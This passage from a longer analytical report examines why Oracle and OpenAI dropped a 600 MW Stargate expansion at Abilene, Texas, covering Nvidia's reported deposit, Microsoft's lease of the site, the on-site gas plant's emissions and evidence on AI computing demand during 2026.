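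OpenAI could more easily keep its plans flexible by moving capacity between sites, as the 4.5-gigawatt agreement seemed to allow. In March, Katti said that OpenAI was developing more than half a dozen sites in several states, according to The Decoder. It could therefore decline 600 MW at Abilene and add that capacity elsewhere without lowering its overall forecast. The Information also rejected the idea that the news meant demand for AI computing was cooling.

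Bloomberg's phrase could therefore describe a forecast that fell, rose, or shifted to other places and later dates. The public record does not show which. Katti, who was best placed to explain, gave up responsibility for computing in October 2026 and became an adviser, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*. If OpenAI did lower its forecast early in the year, the forecast did not stay low for long. In August the company leased a campus planned for 10 GW, as much as Stargate's entire original target, from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

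## How the site passed to Microsoft

Crusoe announced a new customer for the site three weeks after Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion. During those weeks, Meta and Microsoft negotiated for the site, and Nvidia reportedly paid to influence who would move in.

### Nvidia's deposit

Bloomberg's sources said that Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and had begun helping it recruit Meta as a tenant. According to Insurance Journal, Nvidia wanted its own chips in the new buildings rather than those of its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Meta declined to comment. Crusoe's statement covered only its work with Oracle, so the report of the deposit relies on unnamed sources.

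A deposit usually reserves a property for a limited time, during which the owner agrees to hold the site or at least give the payer first claim to it. The owner can often keep the money if the payer backs out, and normally returns it or counts it towards the rent if a lease follows. The terms of Nvidia's deposit at Abilene are not public. Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia paid "to secure that space", but Bloomberg's sources did not say what rights Nvidia received or whether it could get its money back.

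Nvidia had no reported plan to rent the buildings itself. It had an interest in the choice of tenant because the tenant decides whose chips to install. Epoch AI projects a capital cost of $25.5 billion for the site, and on its usual assumptions about $17 billion of that would go on servers and networks. Suppose Nvidia expected to make a profit of $8 billion from those purchases. Even if Crusoe never returned the deposit, it would have been worth paying if it raised Nvidia's chance of supplying the site by about two percentage points:

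$150 million ÷ $8 billion = 1.9%

This assumes that losing Abilene would have meant losing the sale. When Nvidia cannot make enough chips for all its customers, as with the first Rubin chips in 2026, it loses little if a sale falls through, because it can sell the chips to someone else. The payment makes more sense if Nvidia expected that by late 2027, when the new buildings were due to open, chips would be easier to get and buildings with power would be harder to find.

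### AMD's deals with Crusoe and Meta

AMD was already doing business with both Crusoe and Meta. *AMD to backstop $300 million Crusoe loan, The Information reports* (Babu, 2026), published two weeks before the news from Abilene, described a Goldman Sachs loan that Crusoe would use to buy AMD's AI chips. AMD had reportedly promised to rent the chips if Crusoe could not find customers for them, which lowered the interest rate to about 6%. But Crusoe was installing these chips in Ohio, and it had told Reuters in 2025 that it planned to buy only $400 million of AMD's new chips.

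Meta's agreement with AMD was far larger. On 24 February, AMD (2026) announced that Meta would install up to 6 GW of its chips and that shipments for the first gigawatt would start in the second half of the year. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) says the purchases will run over five years and quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, valuing them at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest figure that fits Su's description, Crusoe's $300 million loan would pay for about 30 MW of equipment, less than a twentieth of the expansion. Meta's purchases average 1.2 GW a year, enough to fill the expansion in about seven months.

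AMD also gave Meta a reason to keep buying by issuing it a warrant, a right to buy shares on set terms, for up to 160 million AMD shares. Meta earns the first part when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt and the rest as its purchases grow towards 6 GW, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain levels.

Meta therefore seems an odd choice of tenant if Nvidia wanted to keep AMD out. But Meta had also promised Nvidia a great deal of business. Axios' *Meta to buy millions more chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that agreement on 17 February, a week before the one with AMD. Meta needed buildings for both suppliers' chips, and Nvidia may have offered its help on the condition that Meta use this site for Nvidia's. No source has described such a condition. Bloomberg's sources also did not say who might otherwise have brought AMD chips to Abilene.

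### Sales expense or circular funding?

By early 2026, investors were worried about "circular" deals, in which a chipmaker invests in a customer that then buys its chips. The chipmaker reports higher sales, but its own money funds part of them. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and future orders.

Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns* treats the deposit as further evidence of circular funding. According to Stocktwits' *AMD Mirrors Nvidia Strategy With $300M Crusoe Backstop Deal*, Nvidia took part in funding rounds for the developer, Crusoe, in late 2024 and October 2025. Nvidia was thus paying a company it had invested in, hoping to fill that company's building with its own products.

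The payment can also be seen as an ordinary sales expense, like a food manufacturer paying a supermarket for shelf space. The money went to the landlord, and the proposed tenant, Meta, did not need it, since it was planning to spend up to $135 billion on capital projects in 2026. The deposit was less than 1% of the projected spending on servers and networks, so very little of Nvidia's revenue from the site would have been its own money coming back.

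AMD's deals fit the description of circular funding better than Nvidia's deposit does. Under the loan guarantee, AMD could end up as the customer for its own chips, and under the warrant it rewards Meta with AMD shares for buying them. Nvidia's deposit looks more like an attempt to compete for sites than to create demand, especially as Meta and Microsoft were both negotiating for the land within a week. Still, Nvidia evidently did not assume that the next tenant would choose its chips.

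### Why Meta did not take the site

Meta was in talks with Crusoe on 6 March, according to Bloomberg's sources, who warned that this could change. The Information reported around 11 March that Meta was still in talks and that Microsoft was also negotiating. By 24 March Microsoft had a deal. No published account explains why Meta did not sign, or whether Meta or Crusoe ended their talks.

Meta had money to spend and was willing to lease data centers. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) found that Meta had committed to nearly $50 billion of additional data center leases in its latest quarter. Meta also seems to have stayed on good terms with Crusoe. In June, it agreed to take roughly 1.6 GW from Crusoe at Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri, according to The Next Web's *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*. That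 report also relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

The two sites together offer about twice the capacity of the Abilene expansion. Meta may have preferred them from the start, or Crusoe may have offered them after Microsoft made a better bid for Abilene.

### Microsoft's lease

The Information based its report of "advanced talks" on one person with direct knowledge of the discussions and another who had been briefed. It reported that setting up and running the site would cost tens of billions of dollars, including Nvidia chips. On 24 March, Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Rent Texas Data Center Dropped by Oracle, OpenAI* reported that Microsoft had agreed to rent the project, again citing unnamed people. Microsoft told Reuters it had nothing to share, and Oracle declined to comment. A Reuters source said OpenAI's existing agreements with Oracle had not changed.

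Crusoe confirmed Microsoft's involvement on 27 March. Microsoft had apparently reached an agreement in weeks, after Oracle and OpenAI had negotiated for more than half a year, but it had the advantage that Crusoe had already filed building plans and begun preparing the land. Microsoft may also have been talking to Crusoe before 6 March, since The Information had dated OpenAI's refusal to several weeks before then.

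Crusoe planned two buildings and a 900 MW power plant, which would bring the full site to about 2.1 GW. It expected to energize the first building, or connect it to its power supply, in mid-2027. This step usually comes before the last interior work and the installation of chips, so the date is compatible with the September 2027 completion date in the state filings.

Crusoe said that the buildings could support the next generation of AI chips but did not name a supplier. Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft will install Nvidia's Rubin chips. That would give Nvidia the outcome it reportedly paid a deposit to secure, even though the tenant it had sought did not take the site. It is not known what happened to the deposit.

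Crusoe did not disclose the rent, contract length or total price. It also did not call the arrangement a lease; that description comes from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg and The Information. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the site's owner and writes that Microsoft "acquired" it, but the same page makes clear that this means ownership of the chips. Crusoe presents itself as the developer, so Microsoft seems to have taken the role in the deal that Oracle would have had.

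### Why Microsoft could take it

Microsoft said very little about its reasons. In Crusoe's press release, Noelle Walsh, the president of Microsoft's cloud operations, said that demand for AI was growing and that Microsoft was "focused on ensuring access to reliable and responsible infrastructure at scale". Walsh called the Abilene facility an example of such infrastructure and said it would benefit the local community, but did not mention Oracle, OpenAI or the failed talks. Any more specific explanation is an inference from Microsoft's position at the time.

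Microsoft could afford the site more easily than Oracle could. Like Meta, it had added nearly $50 billion of data center leases in its latest quarter. That was about four times what the two buildings would cost, excluding chips, at the existing campus's prices. Microsoft has also long held the highest credit rating, far above Oracle's. A bank lending to Crusoe against Microsoft's rent could charge less interest, so Crusoe could ask for a lower rent.

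Microsoft also needed capacity. According to Bloomberg, it had stepped up its leasing to serve cloud customers and support its own AI work. Drecksler (2026) notes in *Microsoft agrees to rent a 700-megawatt Texas data center* that Microsoft had paused many such projects for a period in 2025. After that pause, it had good reason to take over a project already under way, and at Abilene it gained the work that Crusoe had done since November.

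The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* recalls a podcast in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted too much computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028. He was looking forward to renting capacity cheaply then. That seems at odds with Microsoft's agreement in early 2026 to rent buildings that would open in late 2027, since it could be paying a rent set before prices fell just as competitors found cheaper space. Either Microsoft got a good price or it was no longer willing to wait, but the terms that would show which are secret.

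Microsoft's third advantage was that it could sign a lease for its own needs, without a commitment from OpenAI. If one of its cloud customers left, it could offer the chips to others or use them for its own models. That made a long lease less risky for Microsoft than for Oracle, which would have relied on a single buyer.

Microsoft, once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, still held a stake of roughly 27% in the company in March 2026, according to O'Brien. The Abilene deal is "a telling sign of how far they've drifted apart", according to the headline of O'Brien's article. The lease shows that Microsoft was planning large sites without OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of a quarrel, because OpenAI had already turned the site down. As a shareholder, Microsoft also profits if OpenAI does well. Microsoft has not said who will use the chips, and Epoch AI names it only as the "likely" user, so it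 could offer OpenAI some of the capacity.

Microsoft soon took over another project that had not suited OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported on 15 April that Microsoft would rent 30,000 more Rubin chips at a campus in Narvik, where it had already committed $6.2 billion. OpenAI had discussed using the capacity but never reached an agreement with Nscale, which runs the campus. Microsoft was renting chips from Nscale, so the contract is different from the one at Abilene.

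Microsoft accepted the expansion even though it would get power no earlier than OpenAI would have, and no more room. These reported drawbacks may have mattered to OpenAI, but they did not deter every large buyer.

### The gas plant and its emissions

The expansion will depend on power generated on site much more than the existing campus does. Crusoe says the new plant will provide "dedicated energy" to the site. It will sit "behind the meter", so its electricity can reach the buildings without passing through the public grid. A large battery will work alongside the plant, and batteries can respond to sudden changes in demand faster than turbines.

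The new plant will almost certainly burn gas. Crusoe did not name the fuel in its announcement, but the developers have applied for a permit for gas turbines.

How much carbon dioxide it emits will depend mostly on how many hours it runs. A backup plant may run for only a few days a year, but a main power supply runs nearly all the time. At full output all year, the new plant would generate:

900 MW × 8,760 hours = 7.9 million megawatt-hours

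Gas plants typically emit 0.4 to 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so this one would emit roughly 3 to 4 million tonnes a year at full power. Actual emissions should be lower, because the buildings will not always draw full power and Crusoe may keep some turbines in reserve. Neither Crusoe nor Microsoft has published an estimate.

O'Brien says the AI race has made it harder for technology companies to keep their promises to cut emissions. OpenAI faced the same problem next door. "We're burning gas to run this data center," Sam Altman said on a visit to Abilene in 2025, adding that Stargate hoped to rely on many other power sources in the long run. His remark suggests that the existing plant was more than a backup at the time.

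Companies that build their own power plants usually argue that this protects other grid customers. Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI*, a post about its new campus at Pecos, also in West Texas, promises that the company's growth will strengthen local energy resources rather than strain them. In June 2026 the oil company Chevron agreed to supply dedicated electricity to a Microsoft data center in West Texas for 20 years, according to Pattanaik's *Chevron and Microsoft sign power deal for data centre in Texas, US* (2026). A separate supply can ease shortages on the grid, but it does not reduce emissions if the power comes from gas.

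Local officials welcomed the Abilene project. Crusoe expects the eight existing buildings to bring in up to 32% of the city's budgeted property tax revenue, and the expansion would add to that. Abilene's mayor, Weldon Hurt, said it would support restaurants and home builders and create well-paid jobs.

### Progress since March

In July, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no computers running. The entry's most recent satellite image dated from 16 January, before Microsoft's deal, so it does not show how much Crusoe had built since. The entry cites the application for an air permit but no permit.

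Crusoe's announcement did not name any lenders or investors for the two buildings. If the owners again paid about a third of the cost in cash, they would need around $4 billion at the existing campus's prices. In September Crusoe raised nearly that much, $3.9 billion, at a valuation of $30.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*). Its valuation had been just over $10 billion eleven months earlier. But the money is for the whole company, and Crusoe had previously shared the cost at Abilene with partners such as Blue Owl.

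Crusoe has many other projects to pay for. ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported in June that Crusoe had contracts for about 4.9 GW of data centers, even after pausing construction of a 1.8 GW campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, at the client's request. That same month, the company arranged to buy about 750 MW of gas engines from Bergen Engines, 438 MW under contract and the rest under a letter of intent. Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026) does not identify the sites that will receive them.

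## Where the capacity went and what happened to demand

The news from Abilene could have meant that demand for AI computing was weakening, with OpenAI the first large customer to cut back. It could also have meant that OpenAI wanted as much computing as before but had moved its order elsewhere, or that OpenAI had trimmed its own plans while other companies kept buying.

### How investors reacted

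Oracle's shares closed 1.1% lower on Friday 6 March, according to *Oracle, OpenAI Scrap Texas AI Data Center Expansion Plans; Meta Eyes Site* (Suresh, 2026). Some companies with no reported part in the talks fell further. Bloom Energy, which makes gas-fed fuel cells for data centers, lost more than 15%, the data center developer Applied Digital more than 10%, and CoreWeave more than 2%. On Monday 9 March SoftBank, a partner in Stargate and a major shareholder in OpenAI, fell 9.8% in Tokyo. Oracle gained about 9% on 11 March, the day after it published its results.

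The falls in Bloom Energy's and Applied Digital's share prices suggest that some investors feared a wider slowdown, since a customer that only changes location still needs power equipment and buildings. But those investors had read the same article as everyone else, knew no more about OpenAI's reasons, and could have been wrong. Share prices also respond to other news. Monday was Tokyo's first session after the report, so SoftBank's fall included the market's reaction to everything else that had happened over the weekend.

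On 27 April, seven weeks after Bloom Energy's shares fell, Oracle (2026) announced that Bloom's fuel cells would power its entire New Mexico campus for OpenAI. Oracle planned to install up to 2.45 GW of them in place of gas turbines and diesel generators.

The rise in Oracle's share price on 11 March is just as hard to interpret. Its results showed both strong demand and new contracts under which customers paid for their own chips, and investors may have been responding to either.

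Oracle's shares lost almost 4% on 14 August, when a gas pipeline for the New Mexico campus, which it had already leased, was delayed by nearly six months, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.2%, according to The Motley Fool's *Why Oracle Stock Got Trounced Today* (2026). The delay threatened income that investors were already expecting. Oracle had never signed a lease for the Abilene expansion, and giving it up spared the company a large new commitment, which may be why its shares hardly moved in March.

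### The other Stargate sites

Oracle has four other large sites for OpenAI. The table combines Oracle's published contract and delivery dates with power estimates from Epoch AI.

| Site | Developer | Oracle's contract | Facility power | IT power | First delivery to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | August 2025 | 2.0 GW | 1,400 MW | First half of 2027 |
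| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | September 2025 | 2.2 GW | 1,750 MW | First half of 2027 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | September 2025 | 1.3 GW | No estimate | Second half of 2027 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | October 2025 | 1.4 GW | 988 MW | Second half of 2027 |

Together the four sites would draw about 6.9 GW. Epoch AI expects the developers to finish all of them by the end of 2028.

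The Shackelford County campus is 20 km from the Abilene campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects ten buildings of 140 MW each, filled with Rubin chips. Vantage had planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, but a state filing now says its construction will end on 15 February 2027. Epoch AI allows another six months for installing and testing the equipment, so it expects the building to be fully operational in August 2027.

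The campus will make all its own electricity. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists 2.58 GW of generating capacity and no plans to connect to the grid. The site should draw 2.0 GW, and the extra capacity is presumably there because the campus can't rely on the grid when some generators are out of service.

The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, is the largest of the four and has had the most trouble. It too will be off the grid, so it depends on a reliable gas supply. According to Hess (2026), in *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns*, local concerns about energy use had pushed up the cost of the $165 billion project by July. In August the pipeline company delayed the pipeline's completion from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027. The state's land commissioner had twice refused the route over water use and emissions, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion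 Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from an obligation it can't meet because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle wanted the right to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 target date, and was not trying to leave the project. The payments at stake are large, since Cleanview says Oracle's lease runs 18 years.

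Oracle told CNBC that the project "remains on our planned schedule". The developer's parent company, Blue Owl, which also owns part of the Abilene campus, said the notice did not change the financial commitments. But the project still faced permitting delays in October, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

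Oracle's promise of a first delivery by mid-2027 looks optimistic. If the pipeline opens on its new date, Oracle and the developer will have five months to start the fuel cells and bring a building into use. In satellite images from June 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) found structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs. It estimates that the whole campus will be finished at the end of 2028.

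The two northern sites will use the public grid. In Wisconsin, Vantage was building the first data hall in late August 2026. The transmission company was still seeking approval for a project to connect the campus and had to revise its application, according to a notice Oracle published in September.

The contractor Walbridge formally broke ground at the Michigan site in June 2026, after land clearing started the previous December (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). Oracle expects to receive the network core, the equipment that connects the buildings, by the end of 2026, earlier than planned. The computers cannot run until the utility, DTE Energy, supplies electricity. DTE is due to supply full power in December 2027 but can take up to a year longer, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* (2026) assumes that the three buildings will open at the end of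 2028.

SoftBank is responsible for two smaller sites outside the agreement with Oracle. Its subsidiary SB Energy is building a 1.2 GW campus in Milam County, Texas, where the first building was due in October 2026, according to filings. The site at Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a factory for AI servers, and Epoch AI expects its data center to draw no more than 0.3 GW.

Oracle and its developers kept building at all four of their sites after March. This is only moderate evidence that OpenAI still wanted the capacity, because Oracle had signed the contracts in 2025 and would have had to keep paying for the sites even if OpenAI's needs had fallen.

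### Did another site receive Abilene's 600 MW?

Neither OpenAI's Sachin Katti nor Reuters' source named the site that was to supply the capacity instead.

Oracle had signed for all four sites by October 2025, at least four months before the talks collapsed, so it can't have leased any of them in response. OpenAI and Oracle could still have enlarged one of those sites after the collapse, but no company has announced this.

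Michigan is the best candidate, because it joined the programme after the companies had announced the possible Abilene expansion. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the campus, at more than 1 GW, was part of the 4.5-gigawatt agreement. On Oracle's September figures, the other three sites came to about 3.7 GW. Adding Michigan and the expansion gives:

3.7 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 5.3 GW

That is 0.8 GW more than the agreement required. Without the expansion, the total would still have been about 4.7 GW, so from October 2025 Oracle could meet its commitment without building anything more at Abilene. This would explain how Oracle could say in March, just after giving up the expansion site, that it had completed the leasing for the agreement.

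The companies do not seem to have planned the Michigan campus as a substitute for the 600 MW Abilene expansion. They said Michigan raised Stargate's planned capacity from nearly 7 GW to more than 8 GW, an increase of about the campus's full capacity. If it had been replacing the expansion, the total would have risen by only about 0.4 GW.

The first three sites may also have grown. Epoch AI gives no IT power for Wisconsin, but at the ratios it uses elsewhere, the site's 1.3 GW of facility power would leave 0.9 to 1.0 GW for computers. That brings the three sites to 4.1 or 4.2 GW of IT power, up to half a gigawatt more than Oracle's figure. The difference could include some of Abilene's capacity. But Oracle never said whether it was counting IT power or facility power, and that alone could explain the whole difference.

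Shackelford County fits OpenAI's reported preference for newer chips in larger clusters better than Michigan does. According to the state filings, the first building in Shackelford will be finished seven months before the first data center building on the Abilene expansion site. By 11 November 2027, when the second expansion building is due, Vantage should have completed six buildings there with 840 MW of IT power, compared with 672 MW in the two expansion buildings.

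The finished Shackelford campus would also be larger, with computing capacity equal to about 3.6 million H100 chips, compared with about 2.5 million for the Abilene campus and the expansion site combined. Shackelford's 1,400 MW would exceed the 1,246 MW used by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data center on Epoch AI's July 2026 list.

However, OpenAI was going to get Shackelford anyway. That site helps explain why OpenAI could do without the Abilene expansion, but a company that needed every available megawatt would have wanted both. Unless OpenAI added 600 MW at another site, dropping the expansion cut its total planned capacity by that amount. The public record is therefore consistent with either a small cut or the move that Katti described.

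### Oracle's deliveries

Demand can be seen more broadly in Oracle's business outside Abilene. Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle delivered more than 400 MW of capacity to customers in the quarter from December 2025 to February 2026, 90% of it on or ahead of schedule. Its chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors on 10 March that the company had secured more than 10 GW of power and data center capacity for the next three years, according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. The 600 MW Abilene expansion would have been about 6% of that.

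In September Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered another 850 MW since the end of May, with more than 300,000 chips. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Magouyrk as saying that this was almost three times the amount for the previous quarter and 73% of the total for the previous fiscal year. The yearly total was therefore:

850 MW ÷ 0.73 = 1,164 MW, or about 1.2 GW

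Deliveries between March and May work out to roughly 300 MW, less than in the quarter before the Abilene news. The drop more likely reflects construction timing than weaker demand. Oracle can hand over a building only when it is ready, and Abilene's third and fourth buildings were not running until late May at the earliest.

Oracle's customers had ordered most of this capacity long before they received it, so contract renewals are better evidence of demand in the summer of 2026 than even the record 850 MW. Renewals show what customers would pay then for existing chips. According to Magouyrk, Oracle renewed or resold all the chips whose contracts ended in the June to August quarter, at prices 20% higher than before. Most of those chips were at least four years old. Customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips.

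If demand had been weakening, the oldest chips should have been the first to lose customers or fall in price. The figures come from Oracle, which did not say how many chips came up for renewal. The number may have been small, because few companies were buying AI chips on a large scale in 2022. Even so, a 20% price increase on four-year-old chips is difficult to explain without a shortage.

Demand also came from customers other than OpenAI. Abilene received 131,000 of the chips Oracle delivered in the latest quarter, less than 44% of the total. None of OpenAI's four other large Oracle sites was open yet, so much of the rest probably went to other customers, although OpenAI may also use Oracle's smaller data centers.

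### Crusoe's paused project in Wyoming

The clearest sign of weakness after March came in June, when Crusoe paused the 1.8 GW Wyoming campus it was building with the energy company Tallgrass. The campus was twice the size of the project Microsoft had taken at Abilene.

Crusoe said it paused the project at a client's request but did not name the client, according to ServerNews. Collins (2026), in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*, says instead that Crusoe had failed to win customers for the site, including Google. Both accounts could be true if the "client" had been negotiating for the campus but had not signed. On either account, Crusoe had begun a very large project without a customer ready to take it on schedule.

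Crusoe had taken the same risk at Abilene, where it quickly found a client in Microsoft. If buyers had been desperate for any site under construction, Crusoe should have been able to replace the Wyoming client just as easily.

Crusoe still had its 4.9 GW of signed contracts. The Abilene campus and Microsoft's project next door account for about 2.1 GW, which leaves 2.8 GW for other sites and Crusoe's own cloud service. One of those sites is at Claude, near Amarillo, Texas, where the customer is reportedly Google. If so, Google was still interested in Crusoe and in large data centers, and probably objected to the Wyoming site or the terms on offer.

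Crusoe also described a portfolio of more than 40 GW, but this is much weaker evidence of demand because signed contracts make up only about an eighth of it, and it includes projects still under discussion with possible tenants. The Abilene expansion would have qualified for such a portfolio while Oracle and OpenAI were negotiating.

Other developers continued to find customers and financing. *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase* (Vincent, 2026) describes a week of billion-dollar financings and very large computing contracts around the start of October. *Land & Expand* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) reports new agreements in early December involving Amazon's cloud division and the investment firm Blackstone, among others. Customers may have become choosier about sites, but they did not pull back in general.

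### OpenAI's own demand after March

OpenAI passed up the Abilene expansion and also the Norwegian capacity that Microsoft rented in April. OpenAI may well have been trying to stay within its smaller spending plan. Microsoft's willingness to take both sites suggests that any caution was specific to OpenAI.

By August OpenAI was expanding again, with a 20-year lease of SB Energy's 10 GW campus on the site of a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and another $4.2 billion on transmission lines, according to Deutscher. The first 800 MW of computing capacity, more than the whole Abilene expansion would have provided, should come online in 2028.

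The Ohio campus is OpenAI's largest known commitment since March, but OpenAI cannot in practice have moved the Abilene capacity there, because Ohio's first computers will start later than those Microsoft plans to install at Abilene in 2027. If OpenAI had declined Abilene only because the buildings would open too late, it would have had little reason to accept a later date in Ohio five months afterwards. It may have cared more about room to grow, or its demand forecast may have risen since then.

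OpenAI also needed Nvidia's support to make such a promise credible. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW of the campus. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes the space, including up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site for less than its value. That is 700 times the deposit Nvidia reportedly paid at Abilene. A landlord would hardly need such a guarantee if its tenant's credit were unquestioned, though Nvidia also has its own reason to offer one, since the campus will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips. The lease is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI wanted more computing, but weaker evidence that it could pay for all of it from its own sales.

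In early December 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating. Revenue can still rise while its growth rate is flat, and OpenAI's revenue had more than tripled in 2025. But if sales grow more slowly than OpenAI assumed when it signed the Ohio lease, it could again have more capacity on order than it needs. The report came nine months after the Abilene talks ended, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI expected when it declined the expansion.
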